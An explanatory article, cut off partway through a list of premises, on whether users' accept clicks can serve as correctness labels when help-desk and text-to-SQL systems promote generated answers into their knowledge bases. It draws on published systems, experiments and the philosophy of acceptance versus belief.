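# User acceptance as a correctness label in self-improving question-answering systems

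## How a question-answering system learns from the answers its users accept

A question-answering system takes questions and returns answers in ordinary language. Companies, universities and computing centres use such systems as help desks. Recent ones mostly rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write plausible continuations of the text it receives. Some of these systems put a button next to each answer for users to press if they are content with it. Pressing it is an accept click, a user's action that marks a generated answer as taken or satisfactory. The system can then reuse the answer for other people's questions or as training material. Designers hope the system will improve this way without staff having to write new pages.

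The hope depends on accepted answers being correct, that is, true and complete for the question asked, whatever anyone thinks of them.

### Retrieval, generation and the trusted store

A language model on its own answers from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. It has probably never seen a given company's procedure for remote access, and when the procedure changes, nobody can update the weights by correcting a line of text. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses both problems by first giving the model stored texts relevant to the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. For each question, a retriever computed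 a vector and fetched the five or ten passages whose vectors matched it best. A generator then wrote the answer from the question and those passages.

In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how well the passage fits the question. The second is the probability that the generator writes that answer given that passage. A passage that closely resembles the question therefore gets more weight, whether or not its content is true.

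Staff can change what the system answers by changing the stored texts, with no retraining. Lewis and colleagues updated their system's knowledge by replacing the whole store. The generator uses the retrieved passages but is not limited to them. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system still got 11.8% right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, because the generator could draw on its weights. This also means that it can write something false when the store contains nothing relevant.

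Whoever runs the system decides what goes into the store. In an office, the sources are often spreadsheets and PDFs, and *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes splitting them into single rows and paragraphs, each labeled with its source document. In a curated store, people who know the subject also select the material. The knowledge base in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), from an industrial support deployment, consists of troubleshooting guides, known issues and procedures, which are in effect the written knowledge of the firm's experts. A help desk can also keep such knowledge as question-answer pairs. Its curated knowledge base is then the set of pairs that the system treats as trusted, meaning that the generator works from them without anyone rechecking them each time.

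A working example is AskALCF, the support assistant of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a supercomputing centre in Illinois. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant retrieves passages from a curated collection of user guides and vendor documentation and passes them to a language model. The assistant logs the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and any calls to outside tools for every exchange. The developers want to use these logs to improve the documentation, but a human must approve every change to the collection, and none had gone through at the time of writing.

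### One accepted answer and three uses for it

For example, an employee with a new phone asks a company's help-desk assistant of this kind how to restore remote access. The employee can no longer reach the company network from home because the sign-in page requires confirmation from the old phone. The knowledge base has pages on installing the connection software and on signing in, but nothing on replacing a phone. The assistant returns five clearly written, numbered steps, four of which are right. Step three is to delete the old phone from the account before registering the new one. This would be harmless at many organisations, but at this company, deleting the only registered phone locks the account until a technician unlocks it. The employee reads the answer and clicks accept. The log records the click and its time, but not whether the employee had tried the steps yet.

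The simplest use of that click is to store the question and answer as a pair and serve the answer again. The next employee with a new phone immediately gets the same five steps, word for word, with almost no computation. Moving a generated answer into the curated knowledge base in this way is called promotion, and the conditions for it vary considerably between systems.

The system can instead show the model the accepted pair, as a source of facts or an example of a good answer, and have it write a new answer. Step three may then appear in the reply to a different question, such as one from someone who has lost a tablet. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a deployed assistant for on-call support that uses stored question-answer entries in this way. A language model reviews each answer against the conversation that followed, then keeps, deletes or rewrites the entries used to produce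 it. It keeps an entry if the later conversation supports the answer or moves on to something else, so even the absence of an objection counts in the answer's favour.

The third use of accepted answers is to train the model further on them, known as fine-tuning, which shifts its weights towards producing similar answers. *Before the Ticket* (2026) describes how developers at Purdue University's computing centre fine-tuned a small model on 11,244 pairs of questions and resolutions from old support tickets. On 400 tickets the model had not seen, its score for textual similarity to the centre's own resolutions rose from 0.06 to 0.27, and two other language models acting as judges rated its answers the most correct on average. This shows that a model can learn something useful from a help desk's past answers, but it is weaker evidence about learning from clicks, because the training pairs came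 from support tickets, not from users pressing a button under a generated answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot using the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that users can attach to a message. Meta trained one model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward while training the chatbot. This shifts the chatbot towards whatever kind of answer people tend to mark, rather than preserving particular answers.

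These uses differ in how easy it is to undo a mistake. A technician who discovers the mistake in step three can delete the stored pair, and the assistant will stop retrieving it as an answer or an example. A mistake learned through fine-tuning has no single entry to delete. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives the reason for having a separate store as the fact that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its origin.

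### Why designers want the click

Expert judgement is slow and scarce. Jiang and colleagues had 2,174 exchanges from real use to examine, but the fixed set of expert verdicts they used to test their diagnostic method covered only 150 and took three experts to produce. Expert judgement is even harder to get at a company help desk, because the people who could check answers are the technicians whose time the assistant is meant to save.

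Users, by contrast, judge answers for free, and the system will receive their questions again. Jiang and colleagues write, "Every interaction records a real user need." Developers without such records have to invent questions, and the industrial study of retrieval mentioned above tested its system on synthetic ones. *Before the Ticket* reports that most questions that reach a help desk like Purdue's have already been answered in a guide or another user's earlier ticket, and that users keep asking because they cannot find the answer. An answer that one user accepted may well help many others who ask the same question.

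Han and colleagues also argue that expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and that their preferences may not match those of the people who use the product. The case for relying on users' judgement is stronger at a help desk, where the employee is often the only person who finds out whether remote access came back. A technician can compare the five steps with the procedure, but does not see what happened on the employee's screen.

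How many clicks a service gets depends on its size. Only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a heart, but that was enough for a training set of a million examples, in which the developers raised the share of hearts to a tenth. At the same rate, a help desk that answers a thousand questions a month would collect one reaction a month. A visible accept button presumably gets more use than an emoji that appears only when the user holds a finger on the message. Still, a small company that hopes to replace expert review with clicks may get one click or none on most of its answers.

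### A deliberate action, an implicit label

An implicit label is a judgement of correctness that the system infers from a user's action without having asked the user for that judgement. Pressing an accept button is deliberate, but the label is still implicit because the employee may have meant that the answer looked right, or that it was good enough to continue with. The button did not ask for an endorsement, which is a considered judgement that the answer is correct and fit for other people to rely on. Han and colleagues use the term in much the same way. They call the heart an implicit signal although users give it on purpose, and they describe it as a practical proxy for satisfaction, which they do not claim to measure directly.

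*The Verification Horizon* (2026), on training coding assistants, treats each user reply as an evaluation of the assistant's previous turn. If a developer restates a requirement in different words, that counts as rejecting the last attempt. A language model labels the replies, under instructions to cite the user's words as evidence and to choose "neutral" when in doubt. It records separately whether the user's reaction was negative and whether it was reasonable, because users sometimes reject work that did exactly what they had asked. Users can also accept work they should have rejected, and an accept click alone leaves no words for a second reader to check.

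Even a label that staff apply on purpose can be misleading. Support tickets at Argonne have a "complete" flag, but Jiang and colleagues found that it did not reliably indicate that the problem had been solved, so their system reclassifies every ticket based on its content.

A system can also let users judge correctness directly. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) describes a tool, built for a small industrial firm, with a "Report Incorrect Answer" button. Pressing it sends the question and answer to a data expert, who gives the user the correct answer and then looks for it in the stored data. If it is missing, the firm adds the expert's answer; if it is there, developers investigate why the tool failed to use it. In the accept-click design, the user's click may be the last check before the accepted answer becomes ground truth,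 the answer treated as correct when the system is trained or tested, even though accepting an answer is not quite the same as judging it correct.

### How often there is a wrong answer to accept

Recent measurements suggest that models give wrong answers often enough that an accepted answer cannot be assumed correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a factual knowledge test of the same name, run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models. The questions call for short, exact answers that only an expert in the field would be likely to have. The models get no documents or tools and are told to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. The paper's example of a wrong answer is "28.0 million Btu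 per short ton". It has the right unit and form, and a reader without a reference table would have no reason to doubt it.

Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined to answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including partly correct answers and refusals, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version of the test has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private.

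In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, the lowest of any model. OpenAI's next release had higher rates, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra still came second of all models in the share of questions answered correctly, so a company that picks its model by that share alone can end up with one that often guesses.

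For a user deciding whether to accept an answer, the more useful figure is the share of given answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its 11% applies to the other 42%, so it answered about 5% of all questions wrongly. That is about one in fourteen of the answers it gave. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm reports an overall score of 48. If that score is still the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as Jackson and colleagues defined it, the model got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong.

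A help desk assistant should usually do better than this, because its questions are easier and it has documents to work from. But when no document contains the answer, the conditions are the same as in the test. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a separate type of failure, distinct from cases where the retriever missed information that was in the collection, or where the model was given the information and still answered wrongly. The employee with the new phone ran into the first type. Suppose a help desk takes 2,000 questions a month and its documents don't cover one in twenty of them. If the test's rates carried over, which nobody has shown, a model that guesses half the time would produce fifty confident wrong answers a month, and one that guesses 4% of the time would produce four.

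Each wrong answer would appear above the same accept button as the correct ones. If users nearly always rejected the wrong answers, a store built from accepted answers would contain fewer errors than the model's own output. But if users accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones, the store would take in errors at about the rate the model makes them, and the system would then present those errors as trusted answers. When does a user's acceptance of an answer justify the system in treating it as true?

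## How accepted answers enter the knowledge base

After the employee accepts the phone-replacement answer, the system has to record the click, check whether it already holds a similar answer, and apply some rule about whether to store this one before a colleague starts receiving the same five steps. The looser that rule is, the more the decision to store the answer depends on the click.

Many of the most detailed accounts of these steps come from text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question such as "How many customers ordered twice last year?" into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. When a user accepts a query, the system can store it with the question, much as a help desk stores a question with its answer. A computer can test a query by running it and comparing the result with a known one, but it can't test a help desk answer, such as the steps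 for replacing a phone, in this way.

### The steps of promotion

A minimal version of the procedure looks like this:

```
when a user clicks accept:
    event = record(question, answer, sources, user, time)
    entry = most similar entry, stored or waiting
    if the questions nearly match and the answers agree:
        add event to entry                   # merge
    else:
        entry = new waiting entry with event
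    if admit(entry):                         # admission rule
        write entry to the knowledge base

when a new question arrives:
    found = stored entries similar enough to the question
    show the model the best k of found       # retrieval priority

when a source changes or someone reports an error:
    take entry out of retrieval, keep its record    # retirement
```

The system should record more than the click that accepts an answer. In *Pistis-RAG*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe a system that stores four things for each exchange: what the user wanted, the ordered list of stored examples that the model saw, the answer it generated, and a label for the user's reaction. If a help desk records sources in this way, a technician can see months later that no source supports step three of the phone answer. Recording who clicked is also useful, because five clicks from one person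 are weaker evidence than one click each from five people.

People ask the same question in different words, so a knowledge base that kept every version would fill up with copies. Bai and colleagues remove duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much content two texts share. This is risky for procedures. Suppose one version of the phone answer deletes the old phone before registering the new one, and another deletes it afterwards. Because the two versions share nearly all their words, the system may treat them as duplicates and keep the harmful one.

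*MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test in a text-to-SQL system. The system merges two items only if their descriptions have a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, and their stored SQL or database mappings are equivalent. If an item fails that test, a language model checks whether nearby items together already cover it, and the system adds it if they do not. A help desk could easily copy the similarity requirement, but the equivalence requirement is harder. A program can compare the structure of two queries, but it has no comparable way to establish that two sets of instructions do the same thing.

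Once an answer passes the admission rule, the system writes the entry. *From Test-Time Scaling to Reusable Memory* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats for stored text-to-SQL solutions, from the bare question and query to annotated corrections and plain-language summaries. None of the richer formats did better than the bare pair on new questions. Extra fields are still useful because they help staff find and remove an entry later. MEM-SQL, for example, links every past query to the items it built from that query, including any it merged the query into.

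Systems usually give priority to the entries most similar to the new question, but they differ in how much similarity they require and how many entries they pass to the model. MEM-SQL splits a question into separate requirements and uses a layer of its memory only if every requirement assigned to that layer has a close enough match. Bai and colleagues also train a ranking model on users' reactions to put the examples in the order that seems most likely to lead to a copied answer. A help desk must also decide whether an accepted pair should outrank a page that staff wrote. Ranking by similarity alone would probably put the pair first, because its text contains a question that resembles the new one.

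These accounts describe how entries are added in more detail than how they are retired. Some systems record which document each entry came from so that staff can update the entry when the document changes. The phone-replacement answer has no source document, so if the company changes its sign-in procedure next year, someone will have to notice that the answer is wrong and report it.

Of all these steps, admission had the clearest effect in the experiments by Wang, Qi and colleagues. They had a model choose answers by majority vote among its own attempts. One store took every winning answer, and the other took only those that passed a check against the known correct result. On new questions about the same databases, the model's first attempt was correct 4.85 percentage points more often with the checked store than with the unchecked one, which did worse than no store. Wang, Qi and colleagues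 suggest that a user's confirmation could replace their check in a working system. They did not test this, and how well it would work depends on which confirmations the system counts and how many it requires.

### One confirmation is enough

The least demanding rule stores an answer as soon as one person approves it. Select AI, the text-to-SQL feature of Oracle's databases, has worked this way since 23 September 2025, according to Oracle's *Select AI Feedback* (2025). According to *Feedback*, a page of Oracle's current documentation, the system stores a generated query when a user gives positive feedback, which means confirming that the query is accurate. When a similar question arrives, Select AI retrieves the closest stored examples and adds them to the model's prompt. Administrators can adjust the minimum similarity and the maximum number of matches, and Oracle provides a command for deleting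 the feedback on a given query.

Negative feedback can also add entries. For example, a user might write that the query should add up a column instead of counting rows. A language model then rewrites the query, and Select AI stores the model's version for later use.

This single confirmation is much more explicit than pressing a button to move on, because in Oracle's examples the user types that the generated query "is correct". According to the documentation, feedback should come from the owner of an AI profile (the saved settings under which people use Select AI). Oracle advises owners to confirm first that a corrected query suits everyone who uses the profile. It also warns against using the feedback command in applications where many users share the owner's database account, since any of them could then add to the store in the owner's name.

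When used as its documentation recommends, Select AI collects something close to an endorsement. But Oracle also writes that end users may give feedback through a suitable application. If a company connected the feedback command to a thumbs-up button, Select AI would store whatever answers users liked, and the stored entries might not show whether an answer had been endorsed or merely liked.

Pistis-RAG relies on a weaker signal. It labels each exchange "copy", "regenerate" or "dislike", and Bai and colleagues define copying as a sign that the user accepted the content. A single copy sets the label for the whole list of examples behind the answer, so every example gets credit, including any that contributed nothing.

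Bai and colleagues tested this with simulated reactions instead of real users. They had a model answer multiple-choice questions with known answers and assigned the reactions by rule: a correct answer counted as copied, an incorrect one as regenerated, and a missing one as disliked. Training the ranking model on these labels raised accuracy from 49.6% to 52.6% on an English test and from 77.9% to 83.4% on a Chinese one. The paper's headline improvements of about 6% and 7% are relative to the starting scores; the absolute gains are 3.0 and 5.5 percentage points.

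The experiment gives some reason to think that a system can learn to order its examples better from labels that track correctness. It provides no evidence that copying tracks correctness, because the simulated users copied every correct answer and no incorrect ones. The simulation did not include cases such as an employee copying five steps into a message to ask a technician, "Is this right?" The stored examples also came from public test sets with known answers.

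### A count that must pass a threshold

A system can also wait for several people to approve an answer. *Hi, how can I help you?* (Mani, Gantayat and colleagues, 2017) describes a help-desk platform at IBM that did this. The platform first tried to match a question to a known question-answer pair. If it had no confident match, even after asking the user to clarify, it searched the company's documents and recordings and returned the closest passages.

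When a user gave positive feedback on a passage, a module called "learning on the job" paired the user's question with that passage as a candidate and gave the pair a weight based on how often this happened. Once the weight passed a preset threshold, the platform added the pair to its knowledge. The module also extracted candidate pairs from conversations between users and human support agents and added to their weights in the same way. Agents could review, edit, approve or reject candidates at any time, without waiting for the threshold.

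Merging questions matters more under this rule than under Oracle's, because the approval count depends on which questions the system treats as the same. The IBM platform grouped questions by answer. The first question to receive a new answer became the "primary question", and later questions with the same answer became its alternates. Merging too little spreads the approvals over many candidates, none of which reaches the threshold, while merging too much lets approvals for one problem admit an answer to another.

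A candidate's approval count can grow slowly. Mani and colleagues reported 453 questions a day across 675 projects, which is less than one a day for the average project. Nearly half of the answers came from search, so an average project would have had about 120 questions a year that could produce a candidate from a search result, spread over all the problems its users ran into. Unless a few problems were very common, most candidates would have waited a long time for even a third approval. That may be why the agents could approve candidates directly.

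Another weakness of the threshold is that a wrong passage can still get in once enough users have seen it, if the weight counts only positive feedback. Suppose that eight in ten users approve a passage when it is right for their question and three in ten when it is wrong. With a threshold of five approvals, the right passage gets in after about six users have seen it, and the wrong one after about seventeen. A wrong passage for a common question can therefore get in before a right passage for a rare one. To avoid this, the system would also have to record how many people saw the passage and did not approve it.

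Unlike newer systems, the platform had some protection because its answers were passages from existing documents or replies that people had written. Its typical mistake was to attach a real passage to the wrong question. The employee with the new phone might have received a useless page from the sign-in manual, but not an invented third step. Mani and colleagues reported how much people used the platform and how much time it saved them, but not how many of the pairs that passed the threshold were correct.

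### A person reviews the change

Under the strictest of the documented rules, users' behaviour can only prompt a suggested change, and someone responsible for the knowledge base decides whether to make it. An early large-scale example is QnAMaker, a Microsoft service for building question-answering bots from web pages and manuals. Agrawal, Menon and colleagues reported in *QnAMaker* (2020) that more than 15,000 bots were using the service. It generated suggestions from users' feedback and from cases where its ranking signals gave conflicting results about which stored answer fitted a question. It grouped similar suggestions to reduce repetition, and the developer accepted or rejected each one.

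Developers accepted fewer than one suggestion in four (the ratio of accepted to rejected was 0.31), and only about a quarter of developers had switched the feature on. The ratio doesn't measure how often users' feedback was wrong, because some suggestions came from the ranking signals and a developer could reject a suggestion that was merely redundant. Still, if the service had applied every suggestion automatically, developers would not have wanted more than three quarters of the resulting changes.

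Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, uses a similar arrangement. Its text-to-SQL service monitors incoming requests and proposes queries for a "Verified Query Repository", and a person decides which ones to add. Snowflake's *Verified query suggestions (Preview)* (2025) introduced this feature on 9 October 2025. According to Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views*, dismissing a suggestion affects only the current session, and the suggestion may return when the user refreshes the page. A bad query can therefore come up for review several times, and a single approval is enough to add it to the repository.

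*GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a fuller review process, built for companies whose analysts query complicated databases. In one case, an analyst at a holding company that owns several sports organisations asks for the best and worst performers. The system includes organisations the company does not own, so the analyst writes that only "our organizations" matter. A language model works out which stored examples and instructions led to the mistake and proposes three edits to them. The analyst can change the edits, try them in a test environment, and regenerate the query until it looks right.

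The edits then go through a regression test, in which the system again answers a set of questions whose correct queries are known, to check whether the edits have made any of its answers wrong. If the edits pass, a person must still approve them before they reach other users. GenEdit keeps a history of all changes made through feedback, and staff can restore the whole knowledge base to an earlier state.

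A help desk could adopt most of this process, but the regression test would offer limited protection because it only catches edits that make existing answers worse. The phone-replacement entry fills a gap without affecting those answers, so it would pass the test and reach the human reviewer. Maamari and colleagues measure the process by how many proposed edits people accept, with or without changes, which does not establish that the edits are correct. They report no figures.

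*FD-NL2SQL* (Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching records of cancer drug trials that combines expert review with a way to bypass it. The system started with 500 questions from an oncology scientist at the Mayo Clinic, each paired with a correct query. When it generates a new query, an expert can accept, modify or reject it, and approved pairs join the store of examples. This review step works like requiring one confirmation, except that the person confirming is an expert and sees both the query and its results.

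The system then creates variants of each approved query, each with one small change, such as replacing "equal to" with "at least" or searching a different column. If a variant returns at least one row, a language model writes a question to match, and the new pair enters the store without anyone reviewing it. A returned row shows that the query runs and matches something in the database, but not that the query answers the question the model wrote. Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that requiring a row favours common conditions over rare cancers, for which a correct query may return nothing.

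With Qwen3, one of the models tested, the system returned exactly the right results for 40.9% of test questions, compared with 26.9% for the best of the simpler prompting methods. With GPT-5 mini, the difference was less than one percentage point. The test questions were variants of the same 500 questions that filled the store, which probably made the stored examples unusually helpful. No clinicians used the system in the evaluation, so the phrase "improves with use" in the paper's title describes the design, not a measured result.

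Review can also happen before the user sees an answer, or collect more detail than simple acceptance. In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (2025), the agent must get confirmation from another agent acting as a database expert before it shows the user a query, and only then saves what it has learned. The customer-support system in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) shows two suggested replies to a human support agent, who chooses between them, notes whether the retrieved knowledge was relevant, and adds anything missing. A second person and a language model then check these notes against the conversation for conflicts before the system trains on them.

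Checking answers before they enter the knowledge base takes time, which is the main argument for looser rules. *Help Without Being Asked*, which describes an on-call assistant that edits its own entries, objects to manual curation because it delays new knowledge. During a service outage, for example, customers need the answer the same day, but a review queue may hold it until the outage is over. A help desk could reasonably apply different rules to outage notices and to instructions that can lock someone's account.

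### An experiment with simulated accept clicks

In *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL*, Urban, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a design very close to the help-desk one, with an actual accept button. A user asks a question and the system replies with an SQL query. The user clicks accept if satisfied, and otherwise explains what is wrong so the system can try again. This repeats until the user accepts or gives up. The system then uses accepted questions and their final queries as examples for later questions.

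For instance, a user wants the average number of items per order. The system averages a column called "o_number", and the user replies that the column only identifies the order and that the system should count items instead. The next query is right, and the user accepts it. When someone later asks for the maximum number of items per order, the system retrieves the accepted pair and can avoid the same mistake.

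Urban and colleagues used three sets of questions. The first covers 11 databases from Bird, a public benchmark. The second has 245 questions on Fiben, a single financial database with 152 tables. The third, Fleet-Sweep, has 500 questions on an internal Amazon database with 150 tables. Its queries came from real logs, and a language model wrote the questions. In each set, 70% of the questions formed the history of past conversations and the other 30% were the test. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, both long since superseded.

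The table shows the percentage of test questions for which the generated query returned the correct result. The last column shows the results when the system also uses "feedback summaries", short notes in which a language model records what each conversation revealed about the database or the user's preferences.

| Questions | Model | No history | With accepted pairs | Gain from pairs (points) | Gain from pairs plus summaries (points) |
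|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Sonnet | 44.0 | 48.5 | +4.5 | +6.2 |
| Bird | Haiku | 38.6 | 46.0 | +7.4 | +7.6 |
| Fiben | Sonnet | 34.2 | 39.7 | +5.5 | +6.8 |
| Fiben | Haiku | 23.3 | 38.4 | +15.1 | +12.3 |
| Fleet-Sweep | Sonnet | 12.8 | 19.9 | +7.1 | +14.9 |
| Fleet-Sweep | Haiku | 14.1 | 18.6 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

Accepted pairs helped in every case. The gain of 14.9 points is the paper's headline result and the best combined gain for Sonnet. Haiku gained more on Fiben, 20.5 points, from accepted pairs together with users' comments that a model had rewritten to include their context. The exact sizes are uncertain because the Fiben test had only about 73 questions, so each question changes accuracy by more than a point. The paper's tables also disagree about Fleet-Sweep. The second table gives the gains from pairs alone as 9.2 and 9.6 points, but the accuracies in the first imply 7.1 and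 4.5.

Newer models still benefit from a store of correct queries. Wang, Pei and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and found that a memory of such queries raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 50.0%. However, the researchers built the test questions from the stored queries, and they knew every stored query was correct.

In the experiment by Urban and colleagues, a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, played the user, so again no person clicked anything. The model received the correct query and result along with the system's attempt, so it could find mistakes by comparing the two. It accepted an answer if and only if the system's query returned the correct result, and it left without accepting after five failed attempts. Every accepted pair in the table therefore passed a check against the ground truth, and the gains show how much a store of accepted answers helps if users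 never accept a wrong one.

Urban and colleagues then relaxed that assumption by having the simulated user give feedback once and accept the next query, right or wrong. On Bird, the gain from accepted pairs fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 for Sonnet but stayed at about 7 for Haiku. Adding other material from the conversations brought the gains to 3.3 points for Sonnet and 7.5 for Haiku. Urban and colleagues were surprised that the pairs still helped, and suggested that even a wrong query had benefited from one round of feedback and could help the system avoid common mistakes.

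For Sonnet, it is unclear whether any gain from the pairs remained. The test used 30% of Bird's 1,534 development questions, or about 460, so 1.4 points is six or seven questions. Wang, Qi and colleagues found that repeating a run on a test of the same size from the same benchmark could change accuracy by as much as 1.7 points.

Another comparison in the paper likely explains Haiku's result. Urban and colleagues also gave the models the same five correct examples for every question, which raised Haiku's accuracy on Bird by 4.5 points but left Sonnet's unchanged. Much of Haiku's gain from accepted pairs may therefore have come from simply seeing worked examples, and a slightly wrong example can still show what a query should look like. Sonnet apparently needed examples that fitted the question, so wrong ones could reduce its accuracy more.

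Wang, Qi and colleagues found direct evidence that examples can help for reasons unrelated to the answer they give. They shuffled a store of examples so that each question was paired with the correct query for a different question about the same database. The shuffled store still produced 73% of the gain from the original. The model was evidently learning table and column names, typical values, and how the tables connect, which it can learn from a query even when that query answers a different question.

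A wrong accepted query could be useful in the same way, but this gives a help desk little reassurance, because the simulated careless users were unusually helpful. Before accepting blindly, they had given one round of advice with the correct query in front of them, which would tend to leave the accepted queries nearly right. The employee with the new phone had no correct procedure to compare with and gave no advice. Urban and colleagues do not report what share of the carelessly accepted queries were wrong, so a company cannot use their result to estimate how many wrongly accepted answers its store could tolerate. They describe testing with real users' conversations as the important next step.

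The experiment also covers only one way of using a stored answer. The system wrote a new query for each new question, using the accepted pairs as examples, so it had a chance to avoid repeating a mistake in them. It has much less chance to do so when the same question returns. Wang, Qi and colleagues re-asked questions that their model had first answered wrongly and then corrected. The model got 1.8% of them right without the store and 96.1% when the corrected answer to the same question was available, mostly by reproducing what the store contained. Those stored answers were correct, but a model that follows its store so closely would probably reproduce a wrong one too.

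## What accepting an answer says, and what it does not

In the main test by Urban and colleagues, the simulated users accepted correct queries and no others. Real users also accept answers for other reasons, and the log records the same click whatever the reason. A click is evidence that the answer is true only if the user meant something by it that is relevant to whether the answer is true, and several other assumptions hold.

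### Five things a user can mean by a click

The employee with the new phone received five steps, the third of which is wrong. Clicking accept means at least that the employee intends to use the answer, whether by following, copying or forwarding it. The employee may also be expressing satisfaction, perhaps because the reply was quick and clear. Or the employee may have stopped looking for help and decided to act as if the steps were right, or may actually believe they are right. At most, the employee is endorsing the steps for colleagues to rely on too.

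People can easily confuse acting as if something were true with believing it. Philosophers call these acceptance and belief, and L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman set out the difference in works published in 1992. Acceptance in their sense is an attitude, which may or may not lead a person to click to accept an answer.

On the usual account, people form beliefs involuntarily, in response to evidence, and cannot adopt one because it would be convenient. Acceptance, by contrast, is a choice. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* reports Cohen's definition of acceptance as a policy of treating a statement as a premise in some or all contexts, and gives the example of a lawyer who accepts in court that a client is innocent while believing, on the evidence, that the client is guilty. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what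 the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept.

A person can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's example of a person who believes a ladder is stable but does not accept this until they have checked it, because a fall while climbing would be serious. Accepting that the ladder is stable means ending the inquiry and acting as though the matter were settled. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another.

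An accept click is a voluntary act, so it is closer to acceptance than to belief, and acceptance does not require any particular level of confidence. An employee with ten minutes to spare may sensibly try steps that have an even chance of working, as long as a failed attempt would do little harm. How sure a user needs to be depends on what that user stands to lose. A system that promotes the answer serves it to other people, who may have much more to lose and would have wanted to check it first.

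### Five users and the same log entry

The philosophical distinction does not show which attitude a given user had. The table lists what five users would mean by the same click on a help-desk answer.

| User | Use | Satisfaction | Acting as if true | Belief | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to close a ticket | no | no | no | no | no |
| Will check later | yes | perhaps | not yet | perhaps | no |
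| Takes a draft to edit | yes | perhaps | no | no | no |
| Had a problem that went away by chance | yes | yes | yes | yes | perhaps |
| Is an expert who checked every step | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the company's system sends a reminder every morning until the user accepts an answer. An employee who has already got help from a colleague clicks accept only to stop the reminders, perhaps without having read the answer.

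Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before fully checking it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) describes a study of 21 programmers who worked with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. Right after the task, each participant watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Participants accepted about 350 suggestions in all and labelled 61 of them, roughly one in six, as accepted without a full check but with a plan to check later. They later edited 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked before accepting.

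*Reading Between the Lines* concludes that this habit inflates acceptance rates, and recommends counting how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes. A coding tool can do this because the programmer keeps working in the same file, but a help desk usually can't. If an employee accepts the five steps on the train and tries them later at home, the log doesn't show whether they worked.

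Some users accept an answer as a quick draft because it will be easy to fix. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a participant accepted a line of code that called a function named "handshake" before checking whether the function existed. It did not, so the participant changed the name to that of a function that did. A system that stored whatever users accepted would have kept the line with the wrong name.

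*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novice programmers using Copilot, found that some accepted suggestions they didn't want, then deleted the code without changing it. Others typed out a suggestion, often character for character, without pressing the key that accepts it. A system that treats every acceptance as approval will therefore make mistakes, and so will one that treats a missing click as a rejection.

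A harder case arises when a wrong answer seems to work by chance, because the user sincerely believes it. Suppose an employee cannot connect to the company network, and the assistant advises reinstalling the connection software. While the employee does so, a technician in another building restarts a failed server. The connection comes back, and the employee clicks accept, believing that reinstalling fixed the problem, and would recommend it to a colleague. In the table, this user differs from the expert in one cell at most, yet the answer was wrong. The employee would also have clicked a button with a better label, such as "I believe this is correct".

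An expert's click can be much stronger evidence of whether an answer is correct. A technician who tries the phone-replacement steps on a test account with one registered phone gets locked out at step three and rejects the answer. If that step had been right, the technician's acceptance would have been based on a test. But unless the system records who clicked and what they did first, that acceptance would look the same in the log as one from the employee who wanted the reminders to stop.

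### From a click to a true answer

To treat an accepted answer as ground truth for later users, a system has to rely on five premises:

1. The user examined the answer.
2. The user could tell whether it was right.
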